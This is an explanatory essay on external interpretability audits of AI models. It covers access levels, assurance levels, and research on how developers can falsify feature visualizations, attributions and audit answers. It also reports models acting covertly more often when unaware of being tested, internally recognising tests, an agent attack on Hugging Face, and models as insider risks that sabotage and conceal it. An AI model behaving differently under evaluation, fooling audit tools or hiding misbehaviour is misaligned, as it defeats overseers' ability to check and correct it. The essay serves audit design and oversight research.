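# Should external interpretability audits assume an adversarial developer?

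## What an external interpretability audit is and where it relies on the developer

An external audit of an AI model is an examination by a body outside the developing company, and customers, regulators, insurers or others rely on its conclusion. The auditor may look at one model, the product around it, or how the company makes safety decisions. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), a proposal from the London testing organisation Apollo Research, lists five kinds of audit, which cover the AI system itself, security, deployment, training design, and governance.

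Some audits need very little from the company. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They ran the services on a diverse set of faces and found severe biases in accuracy. They used only the photographs and the services' answers.

In an interpretability audit, the auditor also uses tools that explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings or from how it responds to inputs. Most of these tools need something that only the developer can supply, so the auditor has to trust the developer to some extent. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than any outsider can learn, but argues that a third party is still useful because it can review sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion. The Frontier Model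 Forum, an industry body, likewise presents outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal work.

### The tools

A neural network consists of many simple units. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit acts on the next. Each input produces activations, the values that the units take as the network processes it. Most interpretability tools are meant to turn those values into something a person can judge.

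Feature visualization, which is used on networks that process images, produces a synthetic picture that strongly activates one chosen unit, and people read the picture as showing what the unit detects. The procedure usually starts from random noise. It calculates how the unit's activation a(x) would change with each pixel of the image x, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, this tends to produce patterns that strongly activate the unit but that people can't recognize. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and maximize a(x) − R(x) instead. With the penalty, the image for a unit that responds to feathers should look like feathers.

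Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give two examples of what an auditor might gain from the technique. They trained a network on images with the colour channels in the wrong order, as a programming bug might leave them. Accuracy scores could easily miss such a bug, but the visualizations came out in the wrong colours. They also synthesized images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds on them. So they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still reported a bird. Few testers would have thought to try this without seeing the synthesized images.

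An attribution explanation scores each part of one input by how much it contributed to one output. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, work only from the model's inputs and outputs. LIME alters the input in many small ways, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP averages what each part adds when it joins different combinations of the other parts. Say a lender's model gives applicants a 60% chance of approval on average and gives one applicant 35%. SHAP might assign minus 20 points to a short credit history, minus 10 to existing debts and plus 5 to income, which together account for the 25-point gap. An auditor who suspects discrimination would look at the score for the applicant's sex or postcode.

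A probe is a small classifier that the auditor trains on the model's activations. The auditor collects two sorts of input, such as true and false statements, and records the activations h for each input. Training then finds weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for one sort and negative for the other. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two sorts, whatever the model writes. This does not prove that the model uses the information. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic used probes and a tool that puts activations into words to look for signs that its model Claude Mythos Preview took its situation for a test. Statements to that effect appeared in the model's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, while the internal signs appeared without any such statement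 at a rate of 6.5%.

An auditor has to know what to look for before using a probe, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to help when the auditor doesn't know. Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as the sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. People inspect the texts on which a feature is most active and name it, so one feature might stand for a particular city and another for flattery. These names are human guesses about what the texts have in common. The auditor can then look through the features for something nobody asked about.

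### Access

An auditor's access determines which tools they can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual terms for access levels from software testing and adds two new ones, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". The table lists each tool under the lowest level of access that allows it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
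|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions, hand-written attacks, LIME and SHAP |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Attacks guided by probabilities; simple probes, if the developer passes on the right activations |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of the weights | Feature visualization, sparse autoencoders, further training of the model |
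| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (how an output changes with each internal number) | The same work, on a copy that the auditor holds |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, results of internal tests | Review of how the developer built and tested the model |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box testing, because an auditor can repeat it easily, apply it to any kind of model and observe the system's actual behaviour. The last advantage depends on the auditor querying the same system that customers use, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

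The main argument for examining a model's internals is that output tests show only the behaviour they happen to trigger. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that this makes black-box methods unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only on a particular trigger). If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one odd eight-word phrase, a million ordinary test prompts will almost certainly miss it. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased.

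The model itself may react to testing too. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and counted how often it then acted covertly. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Nobody with black-box access can edit a model's reasoning in this way. Apollo Research evaluates models as its business and so has a stake in deeper access, but at least for o3 the figures support its case, because a test of outputs alone would have made the model look better behaved than it was.

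In practice, auditors have gained deep access slowly. Casper and colleagues found in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of proprietary systems had involved little beyond black-box access. In May 2026, Apollo Research was still asking companies to give outside evaluators intermediate activations by default whenever a model might be aware that it is being tested.

### One audit from start to finish

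Suppose a company sells a language model as an assistant for hospital staff and claims that the model never knowingly gives a false answer. A group of hospitals wants evidence beyond the company's word, so the company hires an outside auditor.

An audit begins with a contract between the developer and the auditor, and outsiders rarely see its terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Some outside reviewers have had more than twenty working days before a release, but others have had less than a week, and an auditor with four days will mostly run ready-made tests.

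Next the company gives the auditor the model, either as a file of weights or, more likely, as a connection to a copy on its own machines. The auditor trusts that this is the model the hospitals use. Even an honest company can get this wrong because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a deployed system also includes its standing instructions and any database it consults, which change what it can do. In their example, a model with no skill in cyberattacks gains some once its instructions contain the manual for an attack program. If the hospital product uses a drug database and the audited copy does not, the two may give different answers about doses.

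The auditor also trusts that the developer did not train the model to look good on the audit, which a company could do even if it deployed exactly the model it submitted. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases and leave the flaw in place. The findings also depend on which version of the model the auditor tests. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests on a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It therefore wants embedded evaluators, assessors who work inside the company.

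The developer also gives the auditor documents describing the training data, internal test results and safeguards. These help the auditor decide where to look. If the company's own testers found that the assistant invents dosages for rare drugs, the auditor will start there. The auditor can check statements in these documents against the model, but has to trust that the documents are complete, because the auditor can't check a test report that was never included. Interviews with staff can fill some gaps if the company makes knowledgeable people available and they feel free to talk.

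The auditor now chooses the tools, and a probe is the natural start for this claim. The auditor writes several thousand medical statements, half of them false, trains a probe to tell from the activations which ones the model treats as true, and then looks for cases where the probe and the model's answer disagree. Sparse autoencoders might turn up features for evasion or guessing, but training one on a large model is expensive, and a small audit firm may end up borrowing the developer's. A similar dependence already exists with the internal controls that some companies use to make a model less aware of tests. Apollo Research asks companies to let outside evaluators use equivalent controls, and an evaluator who accepts relies on a tool that the audited company built.

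The audit runs in an environment that the developer usually provides, and the auditor trusts that nobody is observing it. If the company logs the session, it learns every test statement on the auditor's list and can train the next version of the model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, partly to protect tests that they have held back. With de facto white-box access, the activations reach the auditor through the developer's software, so the auditor also trusts that they are the ones the model produced.

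Finally, the auditor writes a report. The company will normally see a draft, to correct factual errors and remove secrets, and the hospitals may get only a summary. The hospitals then have to trust that the model doesn't change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks" as companies adjust models and the surrounding software. The same paper grades audits on four assurance levels, according to how much they take on trust. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

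An audit can fail even if everyone involved is honest. An engineer may upload last month's version of the model, or staff may forget to hand over a test report. But any gap that allows such a mistake also lets a company mislead the auditor on purpose.

### The early proposals

The idea of auditing models with interpretability tools took shape in 2019 and 2020. Nguyen and colleagues ended their 2019 survey by suggesting that feature visualization might go into "the testbeds for AI applications". *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, November 2019) reports that Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, saw four ways in which interpretability could make advanced AI safer, and ranked catching problems through an audit before deployment first. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and colleagues expected interpretability to become "a key component of AI system audits"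 in sensitive fields. They also warned that misleading explanations could produce unjustified trust. Their concern was with methods that give clear explanations where no clarity is possible, a fault in the tool that can occur without ill will from anyone.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, imagined a startup that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator whose audit uses feature visualization. They built networks that would let it do so, but wrote that such a scenario "may rarely be plausible" and that they did not know whether it would become realistic. If such cases are rare, an auditor might reasonably assume the developer is honest and spend the available time looking for mistakes. Alternatively, the auditor could design the audit so that its conclusion would hold even if the developer had tried to deceive them, and accept any added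 expense, need for more access or loss of goodwill. The choice between these approaches is still disputed.

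## What it means to assume an adversarial developer

People who disagree about whether auditors should assume an adversarial developer often mean different things by "assume". It can mean believing that this particular developer is probably dishonest. It can mean following a design rule, under which the auditor plans the work so that the conclusion would still be right if the developer were dishonest. Or it can mean putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that the auditor accepts only the claims the developer shows to be true. An auditor can follow the design rule, or put the burden of proof on the developer, while thinking that the developer is almost certainly honest.

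### Belief, design rule and burden of proof

Researchers who build secure audit methods usually follow the design rule. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) covers audits in which the auditor never sees the model and relies on a cryptographic protocol to check it. In the paper's threat model, which describes what an attacker can do, the company is the attacker and can submit any model and any data. This defines what the protocol has to withstand, whether or not any company has ever cheated. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the provider as a "malicious adversary", although they accept that providers can also distort an audit inadvertently. They let the adversary change any of its answers in any way, because a method that withstands arbitrary changes also withstands milder ones.

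An audit's designer has to decide how adversarial a developer to plan for. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a method for auditing companies that run language models for customers over the internet, and it assumes a provider that is "rational and economically motivated". Such a provider might run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, but it won't cheat in ways that cost it money. The method also assumes that a cheating provider misbehaves on at least 10% of queries. Neither assumption covers a company willing to spend money to hide one rare and dangerous behaviour.

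The design rule doesn't depend on a low opinion of developers. Suppose 100 companies submit models, ten of the models have a serious flaw, and two of those ten companies conceal it. An audit that finds every flaw except the concealed ones fails eight models and passes 92, of which two, or about 2%, are flawed. A hospital might accept that risk in a model that schedules appointments but not in one that calculates drug doses, even though it thinks 98 of the 100 companies are honest. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the only flaws left are the concealed ones. The design rule adds something only if there is some chance of deception, but that chance can be small if the possible harm is large.

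Putting the burden of proof on the developer requires even less suspicion. Drug manufacturers have to show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective, and this requirement isn't an accusation. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The auditor can do this without knowing whether the company had something to hide or its lawyers were nervous.

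An auditor can follow one of these rules without the other. One who demands a document for every claim, but never checks whether the documents are genuine, puts the burden of proof on the developer but has no protection against forgery. If an auditor keeps the tests secret but clears every developer that doesn't fail them, the tests are harder to game, but the burden of proof stays with the auditor.

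### From honest error to falsified records

Companies can mislead an auditor in many ways, several of which don't involve lying. In an honest error, the company unknowingly hands over something wrong. Godinot and colleagues mention that platforms have given researchers data with errors serious enough to undermine published work. A negligent company might say that it checks every release for invented drug doses when its staff skip the check in busy weeks. Selective disclosure is harder to classify because every document may be genuine. The company leaves out the unfavourable ones, or offers its best-behaved model for audit while running a riskier one internally. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness", and an auditor can make it even if the company does nothing to encourage it.

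A company can also search for a model that gives the answer it wants. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual people. It counts a model as near-equal if its error is at most a small percentage, ε, above the best model's. In soft manipulation, the company trains many ordinary models, varying defensible choices such as how to treat missing values, and reports the near-equal one that suits it. In hard manipulation, it trains a model as usual and then edits the weights directly. Say an applicant complains that a lender refused her because of her sex. The lender could train two thousand models and show the auditor one that is just as accurate and approves her.

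Chou and colleagues tried this on four standard datasets, training between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each. With ε at 1%, at least one near-equal model reversed the original decision for 4.6% of people in the census income data, 12.8% in the home-equity loan data, 38.4% in the rearrest data and 48.5% in the German credit data. The German figure comes from only 200 people. When they also required the models to match on further measures of accuracy and on fairness between groups, the figures fell to 3.4%, 9.3%, 22.9% and 35.0%.

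Hard manipulation can change the result for almost anyone. In many models, the final score for a person x depends on θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features the model computes for that person and θ is the last set of weights. The company looks for a change d to θ such that d·φ(x) equals the shift it wants for one person, while d·φ(x′) = 0 for everyone else whose results count towards the model's accuracy score. Such a change exists for anyone whose list of features is not a weighted sum of those other people's lists. Roughly, the model needs at least as many adjustable weights as there are people. Across the four datasets, Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one while keeping the error within 1% of the original model's.

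They then worked out which kind of manipulation an auditor would notice. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| + Black-box testing | Passes | Passes |
| + Training data and code | Exposed | Passes |
| + Pre-registration | Exposed | Exposed |

An edited model answers all test queries consistently, so the auditor needs the training data and code to detect the edit. Rerunning the code on that data reproduces the unedited original. This check doesn't catch soft manipulation, in which the developer trains many models and reports the one it prefers, because the rerun reproduces the reported model and doesn't reveal how many others were discarded. With pre-registration, the developer commits before training to a plan of which models it will try and how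 it will choose between them, and the auditor checks that the final model came from that plan. A developer that has already searched in private can still get around this by registering a plan that it knows will lead to the model it wants.

Pre-registration suits one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a court case. Chou and colleagues suggest that companies keep dated versions of products that change constantly, so that an auditor can examine the model that made a disputed decision. They worked with tables of data and say that language models may behave differently.

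They also assume in their table that developers avoid outright fabrication for fear of penalties and prefer to describe an edit vaguely, for example as "post-processing". A developer that handed over false code could pass at the third level too. Falsifying answers can be even easier. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often a model approves people from two groups, using 200 queries for each group. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so a company whose gap is one percentage point above the limit has to falsify only two answers to pass.

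The auditor may never learn why a model misleads. Chou and colleagues point out that a coding agent told to improve some measure could carry out either kind of manipulation without anyone at the company intending it. Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik (2025) argue in *The AI-Fraud Diamond* that the opacity of AI systems makes it very hard to prove that a faulty result was deliberate rather than accidental. Their evidence is preliminary interviews with auditors at two of the Big Four accounting firms, who also complained of limited access and technical expertise. If Zweers and colleagues are right, auditors who wait for proof of dishonesty before guarding against it will rarely guard against it.

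### Conflicting interests without malice

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) defines a setting as adversarial based solely on whether the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing. For example, a company that builds a skin cancer detector wants to give the doctors who use it the most helpful explanations it can.

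Bordt and colleagues' main example is a bank that has refused a loan. The bank expects that the customer may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has no incentive to reveal how the system really works and some incentive to make the decision look indisputable. They argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, and they show four attribution methods giving markedly different scores for the same person and the same model. The bank can therefore pick a respectable method that happens to favour it and describe the calculation truthfully, without anyone there wishing the customer harm.

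The loan customer fits the definition well, partly because the exchange happens only once. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations build trust when the explainer expects to deal with the same person for a long time, because a bad explanation then has consequences for the explainer. A bank that will never see the applicant again risks little by giving a bad explanation.

An internal debugging team is the standard cooperative case, and the label usually fits because the engineers want to know what is wrong. It fits less well shortly before a launch. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. If a team's finding would delay a release, its managers have an interest in not hearing it.

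The regulator is the difficult case because its relationship with the company seems only partly adversarial. Bordt and colleagues call the setting adversarial because an outside examiner wants as much information as possible and the company wants to disclose as little as possible. But a company and its regulator both want to find a fault that could injure patients and ruin the company. Their interests conflict over faults that are expensive to fix and cheap to leave alone, or that would bring a fine. The regulator will also be back next year, which gives the company a reason to be truthful, by the same reasoning about long relationships.

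It is more useful to ask about a particular claim than about the parties in general. Would the company lose something if the auditor found the truth? If the claim is that a hospital assistant never knowingly gives a false answer, it would. By this test, almost every external audit includes some adversarial claims. But the test identifies incentives and gives very little evidence of how often companies act on them, so the argument supports the design rule far better than it supports a belief that developers are dishonest. Bordt and colleagues' practical advice also concerns design. An examiner has to be able to query the system to check the company's explanations, and once she can, she does better to test the system herself and ignore the explanations.

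### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each rests on a different assumption about the company's honesty.

| Level | Access | What auditors can detect | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system for a few weeks or months, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements, largely at face value |
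| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to one or more systems for months; internal records; staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results that the company has cherry-picked; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models over several years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; material misstatements; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
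| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an evasion technique unknown to the designers, or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors can't detect intentional concealment at all. At AAL-2, they use the company's documents to decide where to look but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They also check that the model they are testing is the one the company has deployed. AAL-3 shifts most of the remaining trust from the company to the monitoring equipment and the auditors. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who thinks the company would exploit any opportunity to cheat would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4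 takes its standard from arms control treaty verification, where each side plans for the other to cheat.

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels are not yet feasible. Both recommended levels depend on the company not trying to deceive its auditor.

Interpretability audits don't fit neatly on this scale. An auditor who gets a model's full weights for two weeks has as much access to that model as AAL-3 requires. But if the company chose the model, supplied the records and could watch the session, the audit's conclusion still depends on the company's honesty about as much as it would at AAL-1.

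### The developer, the insider and the model

Sometimes the company is deceived too. An engineer might secretly train the hospital assistant to favour one manufacturer's drugs, while the company gives the auditor full access and sincerely says that nobody has tampered with the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats as a separate risk employees or contractors with privileged access who misuse, steal or maliciously modify models, with motives from personal grievance to espionage. It recommends that companies describe their defences mainly to regulators in confidence, since the details would help an insider. This makes sense only if the company and the regulator both want to stop the insider.

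A rogue insider may differ little from an adversarial developer if the insider is the chief executive, who decides what the auditor sees. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, single out executives because executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents.

A deceptive model behaves differently under examination whatever its developer intends. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models can now leak, sabotage and steal, and may try to hide it, which makes the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider. It adds that misbehaviour in contrived tests does not show that a model will misbehave in use. But an auditor can run a model a thousand times on slightly different inputs and read its activations, which is impossible with an employee. A developer that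 wants to know the truth will help the auditor do this, while a dishonest one might falsify the activations.

In all of these cases, the model can behave well in the audit and badly elsewhere. An auditor dealing with a deceptive model or a rogue employee can ask the company for help, but one dealing with a dishonest company has to turn to others, such as whistleblowers or customers.

### Five questions to ask of an audit regime

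Audit rules seldom state what they assume about the developer's honesty, but the answers to five questions usually reveal it.

1. Who chooses and pays the auditor? If the company does, it can hire a lenient firm and replace a strict one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping, and at AAL-3 they require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

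2. Who decides what the auditor sees? A company that makes this choice can disclose selectively without a single false statement. Unless auditors can pick their own samples, or count a refusal against the company, they are relying on it to choose fairly.

3. Does the developer know the tests in advance? Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam adverts, repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted what they turned up. The regulators got a false impression of compliance, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically. An AI developer that logs the audit session gains the same advantage.

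4. Do the developer's statements count as evidence without corroboration? Any auditor has to accept some of them, if only to find out which systems exist. It matters whether the final conclusion would survive if one of the important statements were false.

5. What follows if the developer misleads the auditor? Rules that accept a company's word can still give it a reason to be honest, provided that the penalty is heavy and there is a fair chance of getting caught. A fine of $10 million with a 5% chance of detection has an expected cost of $500,000, which is little compared with the revenue that a delayed release could cost a large developer.

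## How a developer can make interpretability tools mislead

A developer who knows which interpretability tool an auditor will use can alter the model so that the tool gives a false result while the model behaves almost exactly as before. Since 2020, researchers have made feature visualization, LIME and SHAP, and diagrams of the connections inside a network give false results in this way, using image classifiers and models trained on tables of data about people. The researchers acted as the dishonest developer themselves, so their experiments show that a developer could do this but don't measure how often developers would.

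### What the developer is free to change

The attacks share a threat model in which the developer knows which tool the auditor will run and can change the model in any way before handing it over. The auditor doesn't adapt the tool or its settings after seeing the model. In Geirhos and colleagues' version, the developer can't change those settings or the random noise the tool starts from.

This requires less of the developer than some of the tricks in the last section, because the developer doesn't need to watch the audit session or learn the auditor's questions. The developer can make the results misleading if the auditor simply runs a well-known tool with its standard settings.

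In this literature, the developer's usual motive is to hide bias without losing accuracy. A company might find that its model relies on a protected attribute such as gender, and that removing the bias would make the model less accurate.

### Faking a feature visualization

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualizations without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. In their formal version, a method m is unreliable if m(u) = m(v) for some units u and v that behave differently. If a unit that responds to feathers and a unit that responds to donuts both produce the same picture of a donut, an auditor can't tell from the picture which unit she is looking at.

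Their first attack, the fooling circuit, relies on how little visualizations resemble photographs. A visualization looks unlike a photograph at every step from the initial noise to the finished picture. A small classifier can easily learn the difference, and the circuit uses such a classifier as a switch. Let s(x) be 1 if the classifier takes the input x for a photograph and 0 if it takes x for a visualization. The deceptive unit's activation is then:

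a(x) = s(x) · feather(x) + (1 − s(x)) · donut(x)

Here feather(x) and donut(x) are the activations of two ordinary units. When the network processes photographs, s(x) is 1 and the deceptive unit responds to feathers, as the original unit did. When an auditor runs feature visualization on the deceptive unit, s(x) is 0 throughout, so the procedure optimizes the image to activate the donut unit. The auditor sees a donut and concludes that the deceptive unit detects donuts.

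Geirhos and colleagues built this switch into Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, for every unit in the last layer. They could shuffle the pictures so that each unit displayed one belonging to a different class, or make units display arbitrary images such as the Mona Lisa. The classifier in the switch was correct on 99.49% of held-out images. Its few mistakes lowered the network's first-guess accuracy on the standard test photographs from 69.146% to 68.744%. On photographs of objects that belonged to none of its classes, the altered network gave the same answer as the original 98.62% of the time.

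An auditor may not be able to avoid this deception by varying the visualization procedure. The standard procedure jitters, rescales and rotates the image while generating it. When Geirhos and colleagues turned these transformations off, the pictures changed substantially, but the classifier recognized them as visualizations just as accurately.

The second attack needs no classifier. It uses silent units, which never activate on any training image. Feature visualization searches for extreme inputs, so it usually drives a unit's activation far above the level any photograph produces. The developer can add a silent unit that contributes only when activation passes that level, so it has no effect in ordinary use but controls the picture during a visualization.

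Geirhos and colleagues did this to a layer of 512 units in ResNet-50, another standard image classifier. All 512 units then produced near-identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. On two further collections totaling 15,878 photographs, every prediction matched the original network's. The attack also worked when the visualization started from a photograph instead of noise.

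Both attacks add parts to the network, and Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that inspecting the architecture would easily reveal such additions. That inspection requires white-box access, or at least a description of the architecture that the auditor can trust. An auditor would probably also wonder why 512 units had the same picture, whereas shuffled pictures would look normal.

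### Why one picture proves so little

The attacks work because an image that strongly activates a unit reveals very little about how the unit responds to anything else. Geirhos and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose feature visualization works perfectly, and an auditor gets the inputs that activate a unit most and least, along with both activations. To predict the unit's activation for a new image, she could ignore the pictures and guess the midpoint of the two activations, and she would never be wrong by more than half the range. They show that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error.

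The proof uses two units that share the same least and most activating images, and a series of images that blends gradually from the least activating to the most activating. The first unit's activation stays at 0 for the first half of the series and then climbs to 1. The second unit's activation climbs to 1 during the first half and stays there. Both units have the same visualizations, but for the middle image the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Whatever the auditor predicts for that image from the visualizations, she will be wrong by at least 0.5 about one of the units.

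Knowing more about the unit helps little. The result also holds for networks trained to minimize error, for functions made of straight-line pieces, and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, the proof guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range, but exact prediction is still impossible. Of the function classes Geirhos and colleagues studied, visualization is always reliable only for constants and straight-line functions of a single number. Neither describes a unit an auditor would want to examine in an image network, because an image has thousands of pixels.

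This is a worst-case result. For every unit that an auditor reads correctly, there is another with the same visualization that she would read wrongly, but nobody knows how often ordinary training produces such misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues discuss experiments in which people looked at a unit's visualizations, then picked which of two photographs activated it more, and did better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, because a person's way of reading pictures may happen to suit the units in question, but an auditor has no known way to check beforehand whether it does.

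### The same problem in honest networks

The fooling circuit sends photographs and visualizations through different paths. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in networks nobody has tampered with. If a visualization for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do.

They tested this on an unmodified Inception-V1, using ten randomly chosen classes and ten visualizations for each. In every layer, they measured how similar the activations for the visualizations were to those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In many of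 the layers that scored close to 0, the activations for a cat visualization were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for pizza photographs were.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would score badly by running the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no classes that the network had learned. Except in the last few layers, pairs of photographs from the same class in these collections were still much more alike than visualizations and photographs were. This ordinary kind of unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result.

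The test covers only the last-layer visualizations of one network, and other networks might do better. Even a good score would be weak evidence that a visualization shows which feature a unit detects. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass. A visualization showing realistic cows on grass would pass, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

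Honest developers can also mislead an auditor with these pictures without meaning to. A company might check whether a unit in its skin cancer detector responds to the shape of a mole, get a visualization suggesting that it does, and pass it on to the auditor. If the picture doesn't reflect how the network handles photographs of moles, the company and the auditor are both wrong, and interviewing the company's engineers won't reveal the mistake because they believe the picture too.

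Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a model, not to confirm claims about it. Nguyen and colleagues did this with their captioning network, using the synthesized images only to find an idea to test on a real photograph. A misleading visualization then wastes some time, but it can't be the basis for certifying a faulty model.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always looking at a second kind of evidence, the real dataset images that activate the unit most, but they warn that a developer can manipulate those as well.

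### Attacks that add no new parts

Gradient Slingshots, an attack developed by Bareeva and colleagues, adjusts only the network's existing weights, so inspecting the architecture would not reveal it. The developer knows roughly what kind of noise feature visualization starts from, and retrains the network so that, around the usual starting points and along the way to a chosen image, the direction that raises the unit's activation fastest always points towards that image. Photographs lie elsewhere among the possible inputs, and the retraining penalizes any change in how the network responds to them.

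Bareeva and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the procedure will arrive at the chosen image. Each step covers a fixed share of the remaining distance, so if that share is a tenth, about half a percent of the distance remains after fifty steps. The proof doesn't cover the constraints that people normally add to make visualizations readable. In experiments with those constraints, the attack still worked, but the copies were rougher. When the researchers altered the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50 to display a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball, the visualization showed the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole scene. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%.

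Larger networks were generally easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues tried to replace a cat unit's picture with one of a goldfish in 16 networks of different depths and widths. The narrowest networks lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, which would ruin the product, while the widest lost between 2 and 5. All 16 networks were tiny by present standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

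The paper's most realistic case is a weapon detector trained on data that labeled every assault rifle "not a weapon", so it let all of them through. An auditor working on the unaltered detector could split its activations into features, visualize each one, and measure which features pushed the answer towards "not a weapon". She would find that the visualization of one of these features clearly showed an assault rifle. After the attack, the visualization of the same feature showed a penguin. The feature still distinguished rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector still let every rifle through. Its recognition rate for other weapons fell only from 99.30% to 98.04%.

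Bareeva and colleagues also propose detecting their attack by looking at the real images that activate the feature most. None of the top hundred for the rifle feature showed a penguin. The overlap between the top hundred before and after the attack works out at about 91 images for the rifle feature and about 72 for the wolf spider unit. An auditor has no pre-attack model to compare with, but a feature whose synthetic picture is a penguin and whose top photographs are all rifles is suspicious enough without one. Bareeva and colleagues warn that the check relies on labelled test data and may work less well if the data differ from what the model was built for.

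It also relies on the developer not having changed which real images activate a unit most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues had already shown how to do this in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023). They retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, so that the ten photographs that had most activated each unit in a layer no longer did, while a penalty kept the network's answers close to the original. In the examples they show, other photographs replaced all ten, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, they pushed photographs of goldfish to the top for many units in the layer at once. The early layers, which respond to things like edges and colours, were much harder to change.

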